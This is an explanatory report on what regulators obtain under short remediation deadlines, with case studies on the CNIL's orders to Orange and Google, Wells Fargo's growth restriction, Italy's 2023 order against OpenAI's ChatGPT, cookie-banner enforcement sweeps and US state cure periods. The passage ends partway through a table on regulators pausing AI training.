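# What regulators can realistically demand within short remediation deadlines

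## What is a remediation deadline, and what gives it force?

A remediation deadline is the date by which a regulator requires a company to correct a fault or face a sanction. Data protection authorities set such deadlines when a website collects information unlawfully, bank supervisors when a lender's controls are weak, and state attorneys general when a business breaks a consumer law. The time allowed ranges from a few days to many months. Often the company keeps trading while it fixes the fault. In other cases the regulator first stops the product or limits the company's growth, then lifts the restriction when it accepts that the fault is gone. Bank regulators have long used this pause-and-fix approach, and governments have since applied it to artificial intelligence. Italy's data protection authority halted OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its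 models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### Five steps

A remediation order has a trigger, a demand, a deadline, a check, and then either release or a sanction. In November 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined the telecoms company Orange €50 million after an investigation found two violations. Orange had put advertisements that looked like emails into customers' inboxes without their consent, and its website orange.fr went on reading cookies (small files that record browsing) after users had withdrawn consent. Orange had already acted on the advertisements, so the CNIL ordered it only to stop reading the cookies, within three months, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Orange sent its evidence in time, and the CNIL closed the order in September 2025 without collecting the daily penalty, according to CNIL's *Closure of the injunction issued against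 ORANGE* (2025).

Orange owed the €50 million fine for past conduct, but it could avoid the daily penalty by complying before the deadline. The CNIL checked only whether Orange's evidence met the order's demand. Orange had written a script to delete its own cookies and had stopped its pages from sending new requests to its partners' domains. But the partners' cookies stayed in users' browsers, because Orange had no technical control over them, and the partners could still track those users on other websites. The CNIL noted this but closed the order because, under current French case law, the partners were responsible for that tracking, and Orange had shown that it had asked them for a remedy. The whole process took almost ten months, including the three-month repair period.

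### The legal instruments

The mildest instrument is a notice with a cure period, a fixed time in which a company may fix a violation and avoid a penalty. Texas has one in its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The attorney general notifies the company in writing of the provisions at issue and may not sue for 60 days. Under Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the company avoids the suit if it cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement with documents showing how it did so and any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, said of companies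 in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties." The company itself attests to the repair, and breaching its written statement carries no higher penalty than a curable violation. Connecticut's privacy law had a similar 60-day period for violations the state thought curable, but that right ended on 1 January 2025, according to the Connecticut Attorney General.

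An urgent interim order takes effect first, and the argument comes later. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, empowers an authority to order a company to comply within a set period and to ban its use of personal data temporarily or permanently. If a company is active across the Union, one lead authority normally handles the case in consultation with the others. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 allows any authority concerned to bypass that procedure and act at once on its own territory, for three months at most. Hamburg's data protection commissioner did so on 10 May 2021, provisionally banning Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, as JD Supra reported. American bank supervisors can issue similar orders. According to FDIC's *Cease-and-Desist Actions* (2022), the enforcement manual of the agency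 that insures US bank deposits, a temporary order binds a bank immediately if, for example, its conduct is likely to make it insolvent. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside, and the agency must open proceedings for a permanent order alongside the temporary one.

A final order with daily penalties, like the Orange order, comes only after a full proceeding. A larger one followed in September 2025, when the French authority fined Google €325 million and gave it six months to stop placing advertisements among Gmail users' messages without consent, and to obtain valid consent for advertising cookies from people opening a Google account. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) reports a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay for each of two Google companies. A full year's delay would cost them about €73 million in total, less than a quarter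 of the fine. The daily penalty can hardly be the main pressure on a company of Google's size. The prospect of another, larger case probably weighs more, since the CNIL treated Google's 2020 and 2021 cookie sanctions as grounds for finding it negligent this time.

Regulators and companies can also settle. One way is an undertaking, a company's promise to a regulator, which may be legally binding. Connecticut's version is the Assurance of Voluntary Compliance. Hunton's *Connecticut Office of the Attorney General Issues Annual Report on CTDPA Enforcement* (2025) describes its use against businesses that reported data breaches late, which had to improve their incident response and pay penalties. A similar tool in banking is the consent order, in which a bank gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal. The FDIC may let it do so without admitting the misconduct. Consent orders save the regulator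 time because they typically take effect on the day of issue. A contested order requires a hearing, a judge's recommendation and a board decision, and then takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it.

With a growth restriction, a supervisor limits a company's new customers, products or assets until it has repaired its faults. American banking law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, expressly lets supervisors "restrict the growth of the institution". The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) describes the best-known use, in February 2018. The central bank held the firm's total assets at their end-of-2017 level until its governance and controls improved, but let it keep taking deposits and making loans. Such a restriction has no end date, and it has force because its cost to the bank grows for as long as the bank falls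 short.

### Why regulators give time

A cure period lets a first violation go unpunished. The usual justification is responsive regulation, the idea that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to respond. In the standard statement of this idea, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the broad base, where officials try to persuade. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or suspended licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence.

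Their case for starting low is partly about information. Braithwaite watched many inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, and saw safety managers take friendly inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office would not pay to remove. Inspectors who arrived as tough law enforcers learned little. This is one researcher's fieldwork, not a measured effect, but the mechanism is plausible and matters most where the company knows far more about its product than the regulator does.

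Their other argument is about credibility. Some agencies have only one serious sanction, such as the power to take a television station off the air. It is so drastic that using it is politically and morally unacceptable for all but extraordinary offences, and companies know this. A regulator with several sanctions of rising severity can match its response to the offence, so its threats are easier to believe. In a model by Langbein and Kerwin, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, a rational company holds back if enforcement always ends in negotiation. It does so even when compliance would be cheap, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making delay expensive through rising penalties and more frequent inspections. A regulator that extends a remediation deadline on request, with no consequence, restores the incentive to delay.

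The same logic applies to lifting a restriction. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argued that a regulator should return to milder enforcement once those it regulates cooperate. If a company expects the restriction to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing from making the repair.

Responsive regulation works best in long relationships, where an agency has time to escalate gradually. It works less well when a fault could do serious harm within days, because each step takes time. Interim orders exist for that situation. They start near the top of the enforcement pyramid, at the level of a suspended licence, so the regulator has little left to escalate to if the company does not cooperate.

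### What a regulator can demand

Demands differ in how far they reach into a company. From the surface inwards, they fall on a scale of five levels:

1. Disclosure. Google rewrote the cookie banner on google.fr to tell visitors what the cookies were for and how to refuse them.
2. Interface and user controls. Facebook added a button labelled "only allow essential cookies" after a three-month French order, as Arab News' *France closes ‘cookies’ case against Facebook* reported.
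3. Access limits and feature removal. Google had to stop showing advertisements among the messages of Gmail users who had not agreed to them.
4. Changes to internal process or to the technical system. Orange wrote code to delete its own cookies; a bank with weak security may have to adopt a new information security programme.
5. Structural change, meaning a change to ownership, business model, core technology or internal organisation. The FDIC can require a bank whose board is in the grip of one family to bring in a majority of outside directors.

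A higher level does not always take longer. A company can switch a feature off in an afternoon, while an honest explanation of a complicated advertising system may take its lawyers weeks. Success at one level also does not settle the others, as Google's dealings with the CNIL show. In April 2021 the authority accepted that Google's new banner met a first order on disclosure. In the previous six weeks it had received several complaints that refusing cookies on Google's sites was too hard, according to CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), and these led to a new case. In October 2023 Google added a button that made refusing personalised advertising cookies as easy as accepting them when someone opened an account. The authority still found the consent invalid, because Google had not disclosed that access to its services depended on advertising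 cookies of one kind or another.

### Three clocks

Saying that a company "has 60 days" can mean that it has 60 days to reply to an accusation, to submit a plan, or to finish the repair.

In the Gmail case, Google had about nine months to answer the investigator's report. CNIL served the report on 25 July 2024, received a first written answer ten weeks later, and took further answers until 28 April 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The investigation did not oblige Google to change anything, although the company altered the look of the advertisements and added the refusal button while it was under way. The six months for the repair began only with the decision of September 2025, three years after the complaint of August 2022.

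Wells Fargo's case shows that fixing a bank's problems can take years longer than submitting a plan to fix them. The Federal Reserve's order of February 2018 gave the bank's board 60 days to submit a written plan for better oversight (Federal Reserve, 2018). The bank also faced an independent review, due by 30 September 2018, and said it was confident it would satisfy the order (Wells Fargo, 2018). Staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2020) later found that the bank had repeatedly submitted materially incomplete plans, despite consistent feedback from its supervisor. The order's restriction on the bank's growth lasted until 30 May 2025, more than seven years. Even then, the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* left the remaining provisions in force, and Wells Fargo announced the end of the whole order only in March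 2026.

Progress reports can add to the confusion because they also have due dates. An order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2018), which supervises national banks, required a written report within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A bank could submit every report on time and still be years from finishing the remediation.

A duty to report an incident also differs from a remediation deadline, because it doesn't require a repair. Connecticut had both kinds of rule, and for a time both allowed 60 days. Its privacy law gave a business 60 days to cure a violation after receiving a notice. Its data breach law requires a company to tell affected residents within 60 days of discovering a breach, and to tell the state no later than it tells them, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *The Privacy and Data Security Department*. The state received 1,900 of these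 notifications in 2024 and sent many warning letters about late ones, insisting that the 60 days start when a company detects suspicious activity, not when it has confirmed the full extent of the breach. A company that notifies everyone on the 59th day has met that deadline, even if it hasn't fixed the flaw that let the intruder in.

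## What did Italy obtain from OpenAI in a month?

On 20 March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, possibly including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry, which soon moved on from the bug to the chatbot itself. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the case, lists four concerns: OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, it had no legal ground for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of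 13.

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order that provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not ban the chatbot itself, but OpenAI could hardly run it for Italians without handling their accounts and messages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate. OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union at the time, so the Garante had no lead authority in another country to consult and could act alone.

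OpenAI had 20 days to reply to the order. It wrote after four days, offering to meet, and its managers spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. The company then sent two letters asking the Garante to lift the restriction. At a hearing a year later, OpenAI said that these talks had led to a letter of commitments, and that the Garante's list of demands came after it. Some of the demands were therefore probably things OpenAI had already agreed to do, which matters for judging how much the regulator extracted.

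Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements. OpenAI had 19 days, until 30 April, to meet the first seven, and the restriction would end as soon as it did. The other two had later deadlines. On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the emergency order.

### The nine demands

| Demand | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
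|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how their data train the models | 30 April | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let anyone, user or not, object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests, next to an email address |
| 3. Let anyone have false data about them corrected or, where that is technically impossible, deleted | 30 April | Took requests by the same form and address, and said it was still researching correction |
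| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing "contract" as the legal basis for training on users' data; rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Give users an easy way to keep their own chats out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form through its terms, privacy policy and FAQ |
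| 7. Add an age gate that turns away under-18s by the age they declare | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, but admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who declared a parent's consent |
| 8a. Submit a plan for age verification | 31 May | Sent five options that day without choosing one |
| 8b. Start putting the plan into effect | 30 September | Named a contractor on 29 September, then revised the methods after a short trial |
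| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Published an interview and newspaper pages without the Garante's agreement |

### What arrived by 30 April

OpenAI could meet most of the April demands with text, web forms and a sign-up screen. Almost all of them fall within the first three levels of the five-level scale of how far a demand reaches into a company: disclosure, user controls and access limits. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to retrain a model or remove anything from one, although the demand about false data came close.

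The change of legal basis was less significant than it sounds. The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of six grounds. "Contract" covers uses that are necessary to deliver what the person signed up for. "Consent" means asking first. "Legitimate interest" lets a company go ahead without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on people, who then have a right to object. The Garante ruled out contract for training and let OpenAI choose between the other two. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which let it continue training without asking anybody. OpenAI said it had only ever relied on contract to provide the service, not for training. If so, giving it up as a basis for training changed nothing. The Garante never decided whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data, and passed that question to the Irish authority in November 2024.

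Some of the April package also existed already. Since ChatGPT's launch, users had been able to opt out of training by writing to customer support, and since February 2023 they had also been able to use an online form. OpenAI's lawyers had begun documenting its reliance on legitimate interest on 11 January and had a first draft by 24 February, weeks before the emergency order. A company starting from nothing might have struggled to do as much in 19 days.

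The form for people who did not use ChatGPT was arguably the most valuable thing Italy got. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the Garante thought the training data might concern nearly the whole population. Non-users had no account, settings page or notice. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that it had originally offered them no way to object and had introduced one after the Garante intervened.

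However, the form doesn't change what an existing model has already learned. When someone asks OpenAI to delete their data, OpenAI says it keeps the data out of ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of the training of future models. OpenAI also argued that personal data should count as dematerialised once it has been broken into tokens, the small units of text on which a model trains. The Garante recorded the argument without ruling on it.

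### False statements about people

The Garante seems to have expected that correcting a model's false statements might not be technically possible, because it told OpenAI to correct the data or, if the state of the art did not allow that, delete them. In April OpenAI replied that it was still studying the problem and that people could send in requests meanwhile. In a fuller answer that November, it said that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). Where that did not work, it blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers altogether.

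OpenAI said that complete accuracy was impossible, but that it corrected some errors and suppressed others. Suppression stops the false statement about a person, but also removes anything true that ChatGPT might have said about them. It is a reasonable remedy for someone who has been defamed, but a poor one for, say, a local politician who wants voters to find correct information.

Nineteen months after its first order, the Garante still described the legal question of accuracy as far from resolved and OpenAI's measures as work in progress. It treated inaccuracy as a continuing breach, so it referred this issue to Ireland too. OpenAI could meet the other demands with something identifiable, such as a published page or a working form. But nobody had defined how accurate a chatbot must be about people, so it's hard to see what OpenAI could have delivered by 30 April to settle the matter.

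### From a declared age to a checked one

On age checks, the Garante accepted less than it had ordered. In its press release (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023), it said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's gate let in anyone who gave an age of 13 or more, provided that those under 18 also confirmed a parent's consent. That matched OpenAI's terms, and the Garante's longer-term demand for age verification also allowed teenagers in with a parent's agreement. Under either rule, a 12-year-old could get past the gate by typing a different birth year. The Garante did not reimpose the block, and it later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

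Actual verification took until the autumn. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante five options: a check by an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system, age estimation by AI, a credit card check combined with another method, and questions designed to confirm parental consent. It also noted that Europe had no agreed position on the subject. The Garante answered on 22 June that OpenAI was responsible for choosing and had until September.

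On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, an age-check company, as its provider. It adjusted the methods after a brief trial, and by 20 November it described three. Users could take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary payment of 30 pence on a credit card in their own name. Yoti passed on to OpenAI only a session number and the result. In September OpenAI had put the average error of the selfie estimate at 1.79 years, which is accurate enough to identify most eight-year-olds but not to distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

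OpenAI set the system up only for Italy, whereas it had offered the April objection form to users across Europe. This is probably because a web form is cheap to offer everywhere, while an age check costs money and puts off adults who don't want to show a document. OpenAI also maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that it had complied with both age demands voluntarily.

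The Garante never ruled on whether the Yoti system was good enough. The breach it found in November 2024 was that OpenAI had no age check before 30 March 2023.

### The campaign

In the Garante's view, the information campaign is the one demand that OpenAI plainly failed to meet. On 15 May, the day the campaign was due, the newspaper La Repubblica published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI also bought a page in that paper and another in La Stampa, put up a page on its own website, and proposed making a video with the Garante. It ran nothing on radio or television, and it had not agreed any of these measures with the Garante beforehand.

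Three days later the Garante wrote of its "forte contrarietà", or strong opposition, and gave OpenAI one day to submit a proper plan, a deadline it later extended to 23 May. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages. On 22 June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and that it had too little information to assess the social media part. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called the affair a misunderstanding. It said that at the time it had no marketing department and no experience of campaigns, that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, and that data protection authorities in many countries were sending it questions.

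Timing probably played a part as well. The Garante had tied ChatGPT's return to the first seven demands only, so by 15 May Italian users had been back for more than two weeks. It had reserved the right to step in again, urgently if needed, but did not, and the remaining threat was a fine at some unknown date. Yet OpenAI submitted its age verification plan on the due date, also after ChatGPT's return, so lost leverage cannot be the only reason. OpenAI could write a notice or hire Yoti by itself, but the campaign required the regulator's approval of the content and airtime from broadcasters, all within five weeks. The Garante had set no date for agreeing on the content, and by its account OpenAI never asked.

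### The fine

The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. That was about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, which OpenAI reported as $1.03 billion. The law allows up to 4% for the gravest breaches, or about €38 million here. The sum had three parts:

- €9 million for launching ChatGPT without first settling a legal basis for training, without adequate notice and without any age check.
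- €5.68 million for the campaign.
- €320,000 for not reporting the March leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority within 72 hours, assuming that the Irish would pass it on, although its Irish company did not yet exist.

The Garante also ordered a new campaign, this time lasting six months and with content approved in advance.

Meeting the April demands did not protect OpenAI from a fine for its earlier conduct, as with Orange in France. But the Garante treated the steps OpenAI took as mitigating, and listed the new notice, its better placement and the age gate. The fine for the failed publicity campaign was more than half the fine for launching a product for millions of people without a settled legal basis, because the Garante classed the failure as disobeying an order on which the return of the service had depended.

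### What the court decided

OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the new campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

The reasons in the Tribunale di Roma (2026) judgment concern only which authority had the right to decide. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the lead authority is that of the country where the company has its main or only establishment in the Union. The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU establishment on 15 February, and the Garante did not decide until November.

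The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024 and that only continuing breaches passed to the Irish authority, which is why it had sent the accuracy question to Dublin. The court disagreed, relying mainly on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment in Europe before there is a final decision. The Garante had read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the Board wrote that the problem arises "mainly" with those. The court took "mainly" to show that the Board had not meant to exclude completed breaches.

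The court also objected on practical grounds to making jurisdiction depend on whether a breach was continuing or complete. A judge would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority could examine it at all, and one investigation could be split between two countries, as this one had been. Other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland. The court accepted that the Garante had opened its case lawfully, but found that it was wrong to keep the case after 15 February.

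The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not examine the other nine. It therefore did not decide whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from ChatGPT's launch, whether the company broke it, whether €15 million was a fair amount, or whether the campaign order was lawful. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in June 2026 that the court had never examined whether OpenAI complied, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported. The court also did not annul the orders of March and April 2023. Its reasoning would be hard to apply to them, since OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the Union when the Garante issued them.

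The day after the ruling, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal before seeing the reasons, which became available on 28 May 2026. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed since.

### No lasting sanction, but a changed product

The day after the ruling, Christakis assessed Europe's enforcement record in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), summing it up as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board had set up a task force. Italy's was the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, and it no longer stood. But Christakis also wrote that OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an opt-out from training and deployed an age verification system within weeks, because a regulator forced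 the issue and not because of a fine.

Both findings hold up, though the second is somewhat overstated. Within weeks, OpenAI deployed an age gate that relied on users to declare their age, but verification followed about five months later. Users had also been able to opt out of training since ChatGPT's launch. The new notice, the form for non-users and the age gate do seem to have resulted from Italy's intervention. The Garante found no sign in its files that OpenAI had committed to considering age checks before the April order, and OpenAI credited the Garante's intervention with further compliance measures that it had kept. Pressure from other authorities also helped, as Christakis acknowledges, but only Italy had cut off access.

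He also distinguishes improving particular practices from establishing what the law requires, and thinks Europe has done little of the second. The Italian case supports his view. The Garante got its notices and forms in 29 days, when OpenAI had no European base and wanted its Italian users back. The longer investigation gave the company time to come under a lead authority elsewhere. By March 2026, three years after the emergency order, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It was still unclear whether OpenAI may train on people's data without asking them, and how accurate ChatGPT must be about them.

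## What do other short privacy deadlines get fixed?

Italy's order to OpenAI was a single case, so it cannot show how often short deadlines work. Cookie banners give a better idea. Their faults are similar across websites, and anyone with a browser can check whether a site has fixed them, so regulators and campaigners have sent the same demand to hundreds of companies at once and counted the results.

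### Cookie banners

In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote to 53 of the country's top 100 websites. It gave them 30 days to make their advertising cookies comply with the law and threatened enforcement if they did not. By the end of January, 38 of them (72%) had changed their banners and four more had promised to do so within a month, according to ICO (2024). Several others were working on subscriptions, or on advertising matched to the page instead of the reader. The ICO published that count more than two months after sending the letters, so fewer may have met the 30-day deadline.

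By January 2025, the ICO had assessed the top 200 sites and raised concerns with 134 of them, and it announced a plan to assess the top 1,000 that year (ICO, 2025). In December, it reported that 415 of the 1,000 had passed its tests without any contact, 564 had passed after failing at first, and 21 were still failing (ICO, 2025). Of the sites that failed at first, 96% later passed. Most needed only a letter, or a letter and an investigation. The ICO sent a preliminary enforcement notice, the last step before a formal order, in 17 cases.

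This is the best result in any of the bulk exercises, and it comes from the regulator's own tests rather than from what companies told it. The ICO checked whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site stored such cookies after a refusal. It did not test what sites did with data from people who clicked "accept", or with data they had collected before the repair. The ICO also had help from the few software firms that provide the banners for nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. After talks with the ICO, they changed the options they offer so that a new banner complies by default. The ICO plans to keep testing because it suspects that some sites will go back to their old practices once they think nobody is checking.

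A campaign group got much less. On 31 May 2021 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, sent draft legal complaints to 516 websites and gave them 30 days to fix their banners before it filed the complaints with the authorities. The companies fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% of them still broke the law in at least one way, so noyb (2021) filed 422 complaints. Their willingness varied a great deal with the type of fault:

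| Change noyb asked for | Share of offending sites that made it |
|---|---|
| Remove pre-ticked boxes | 68% |
| Stop using colour to steer people towards "accept" | 46% |
| Add a "reject" option | 42% |
| Stop claiming a "legitimate interest" in tracking without consent | 22% |
| Make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it | 18% |

None of these changes is hard to make, because the sites in the batch used standard banner software and noyb supplied instructions for it. The companies probably resisted most where a change threatened their advertising income, since an icon for withdrawing consent reminds visitors on every page that they can change their minds. All 36 large sites that noyb handled separately, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter, refused to settle. Some companies told noyb that they feared competitors would not comply, and others wanted a ruling from an authority first.

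About a year later, noyb gave a final group of sites a longer deadline of 60 days, but they fixed only 24% of the violations, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*. The comparison is not fair, because these were largely sites that had ignored a year of publicity and warnings from their own software supplier. But the gap between noyb's results and the ICO's is large, most likely because noyb could only threaten to complain to a regulator. It was still waiting for the first decisions on its 2021 complaints when it filed the last batch.

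### Cure periods in American states

California began enforcing its consumer privacy law in July 2020 by sending companies notices that gave them 30 days to cure a violation. A year later, the state attorney general announced that 75% of the recipients had complied within the 30 days. Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress With CCPA Enforcement* (2021) reports that the other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation. The final share may therefore have been higher, but the attorney general's office chose which violations to pursue and decided what counted as compliance.

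The cosmetics retailer Sephora did not fix its alleged violations in time. California said Sephora sold customers' data without disclosing it and ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every site a person visits not to sell their data. Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022, in the first public case under the law. The case came out of a sweep of more than a hundred companies (Byte Back, 2022).

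Connecticut's experience shows how hard it can be to say whether a violation has been cured. The state's privacy law took effect in July 2023, and the legislature told the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured in the first six months. The office had sent over a dozen notices, ten of them about privacy policies. Several companies quickly rewrote their policies, including one that believed it was too small for the law to apply. But every case needed follow-up, and some fixes fell short. In its *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office wrote that it could not yet say how many companies had cured everything.

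By the following spring the office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies alone, and nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), they added working opt-out links, explained how to appeal a refusal, and deleted sentences implying that people would have to pay to exercise their rights. A few changes went further. A telehealth company rebuilt its process for getting consent to use health data and carried out a formal risk assessment, and a data analytics firm promised to stop using sensitive details about Connecticut residents in marketing campaigns.

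The ticket reseller TicketNetwork was much slower. Connecticut told it in November 2023 that its privacy notice was almost unreadable and left out key rights, and that its request tools did not work. The company had 60 days to fix these problems and took about 13 months. It paid $85,000 and agreed to review the notice every year, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). The office also reported sending only two violation notices in a year under new rules protecting minors online, such as limits on features that keep them scrolling. It relied mostly on requests for information because, it said, many of the problems were complex, not visible on the surface and "not easily 'fixed.'" Cure notices are therefore better suited to faults that officials can see on a web page.

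New Jersey's letters fit that pattern closely. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke obtained ten that the state sent to data brokers in 2025. Of the 37 violations they alleged, only one concerned data security, and almost all the rest concerned privacy notices, links and request procedures. The state closed all ten cases without further action. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026) compared some of the companies' websites before and after the letters. One company had restructured its notice and added an appeal route. Another had made modest edits and still seemed to send everyone through a single "unsubscribe" page. A third had replaced its notice, but almost a year after the letter.

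Oregon officials opened and closed 38 matters through cure letters in the law's first year, from 214 complaints. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) describes a recurring problem that a better web page would not fix. Many companies told customers to download or delete their data through their accounts, but those tools covered only the data customers could see, and left out the companies' marketing profiles and shopping patterns.

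### Why several states let the cure period lapse

Most of the early state privacy laws gave companies a right to cure, and many set an end date for it. California's ended in January 2023 and New Jersey's on 1 July 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025), five more states (Delaware, Minnesota, Montana, New Hampshire and Oregon) were due to end theirs between October 2025 and January 2026. *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws*, by the advertising industry association NAI, gives the reasoning that companies deserve leniency while a law is new but should not be able to wait for a letter before they comply. The digital rights group EFF opposes any right to cure as a loophole and praised Colorado for setting an end date for its own.

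*The State of Privacy* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, takes the other side. It recommends that a national law guarantee companies an opportunity to cure, because this rewards those that act in good faith and still lets regulators punish the rest. The records from New Jersey and Oregon give this some support, since dozens of matters ended without a lawsuit. But well after Connecticut's law took effect, the state was still finding privacy notices that companies had not updated for years, as one would expect if companies lose nothing by waiting for a regulator's letter.

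The two sides are closer than they sound, because an attorney general can still give a company time to fix a fault after the right to that time ends. California's attorney general may do so case by case, but companies can no longer count on it. California's cases have also become more demanding. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reviewed the attorney general's seven settlements and saw a move from "interface-level compliance to operational accountability". The early cases were about whether a company offered an opt-out at all, and the later ones were about whether a person's choice took effect throughout its systems.

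### France and the "refuse all" button

On 31 December 2021 France's CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made cookies easier to accept than to refuse. It gave both companies three months to change this for users in France, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. According to JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022), the CNIL cited research that 93% of internet users never go past the first window of a cookie banner. Nearly all users would therefore never see a "refuse" option on the second window.

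Google put "Reject all" next to "Accept all" on the first screen of Search and YouTube in April 2022, at about the time the three months ran out. It started in France, then extended the button to the rest of the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Google wrote in *New cookie choices in Europe* that it had to "re-engineer the way cookies work on Google sites". A small change on the screen can therefore require substantial engineering, which a very large company completed in about three months.

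The CNIL closed Facebook's order in July 2022 and Google's a year later. GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED* reports the CNIL's caution that closing Google's order did not amount to general approval of the new consent windows. The CNIL also gave Microsoft three months to fix its search engine Bing or pay €60,000 a day, and closed that order in May 2023, according to CNIL's *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023). It took the same approach with Voodoo, a mobile game publisher that had tracked players for advertising through an identifier on their phones without asking. CNIL's *Mobile games* (2023) gives the terms as three months and €20,000 a day, and the CNIL closed that order as well.

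Orders like these work because the CNIL names one practice on one service and can see whether it has stopped. They don't prevent a similar fault elsewhere in the company, as the later Gmail decision on account sign-up showed.

### When regulators paused AI training

A company that trains an AI model on personal data can't undo the training by adding a button. Regulators in Ireland, Brazil and South Korea nevertheless interrupted AI companies' use of data in 2024 and 2025, with these results:

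| Case | Length | What changed | Data already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and Meta | June 2024 to May 2025 | Clearer notices, easier objection, removal of identifying details, filters on the model's answers | Meta had not begun the planned training |
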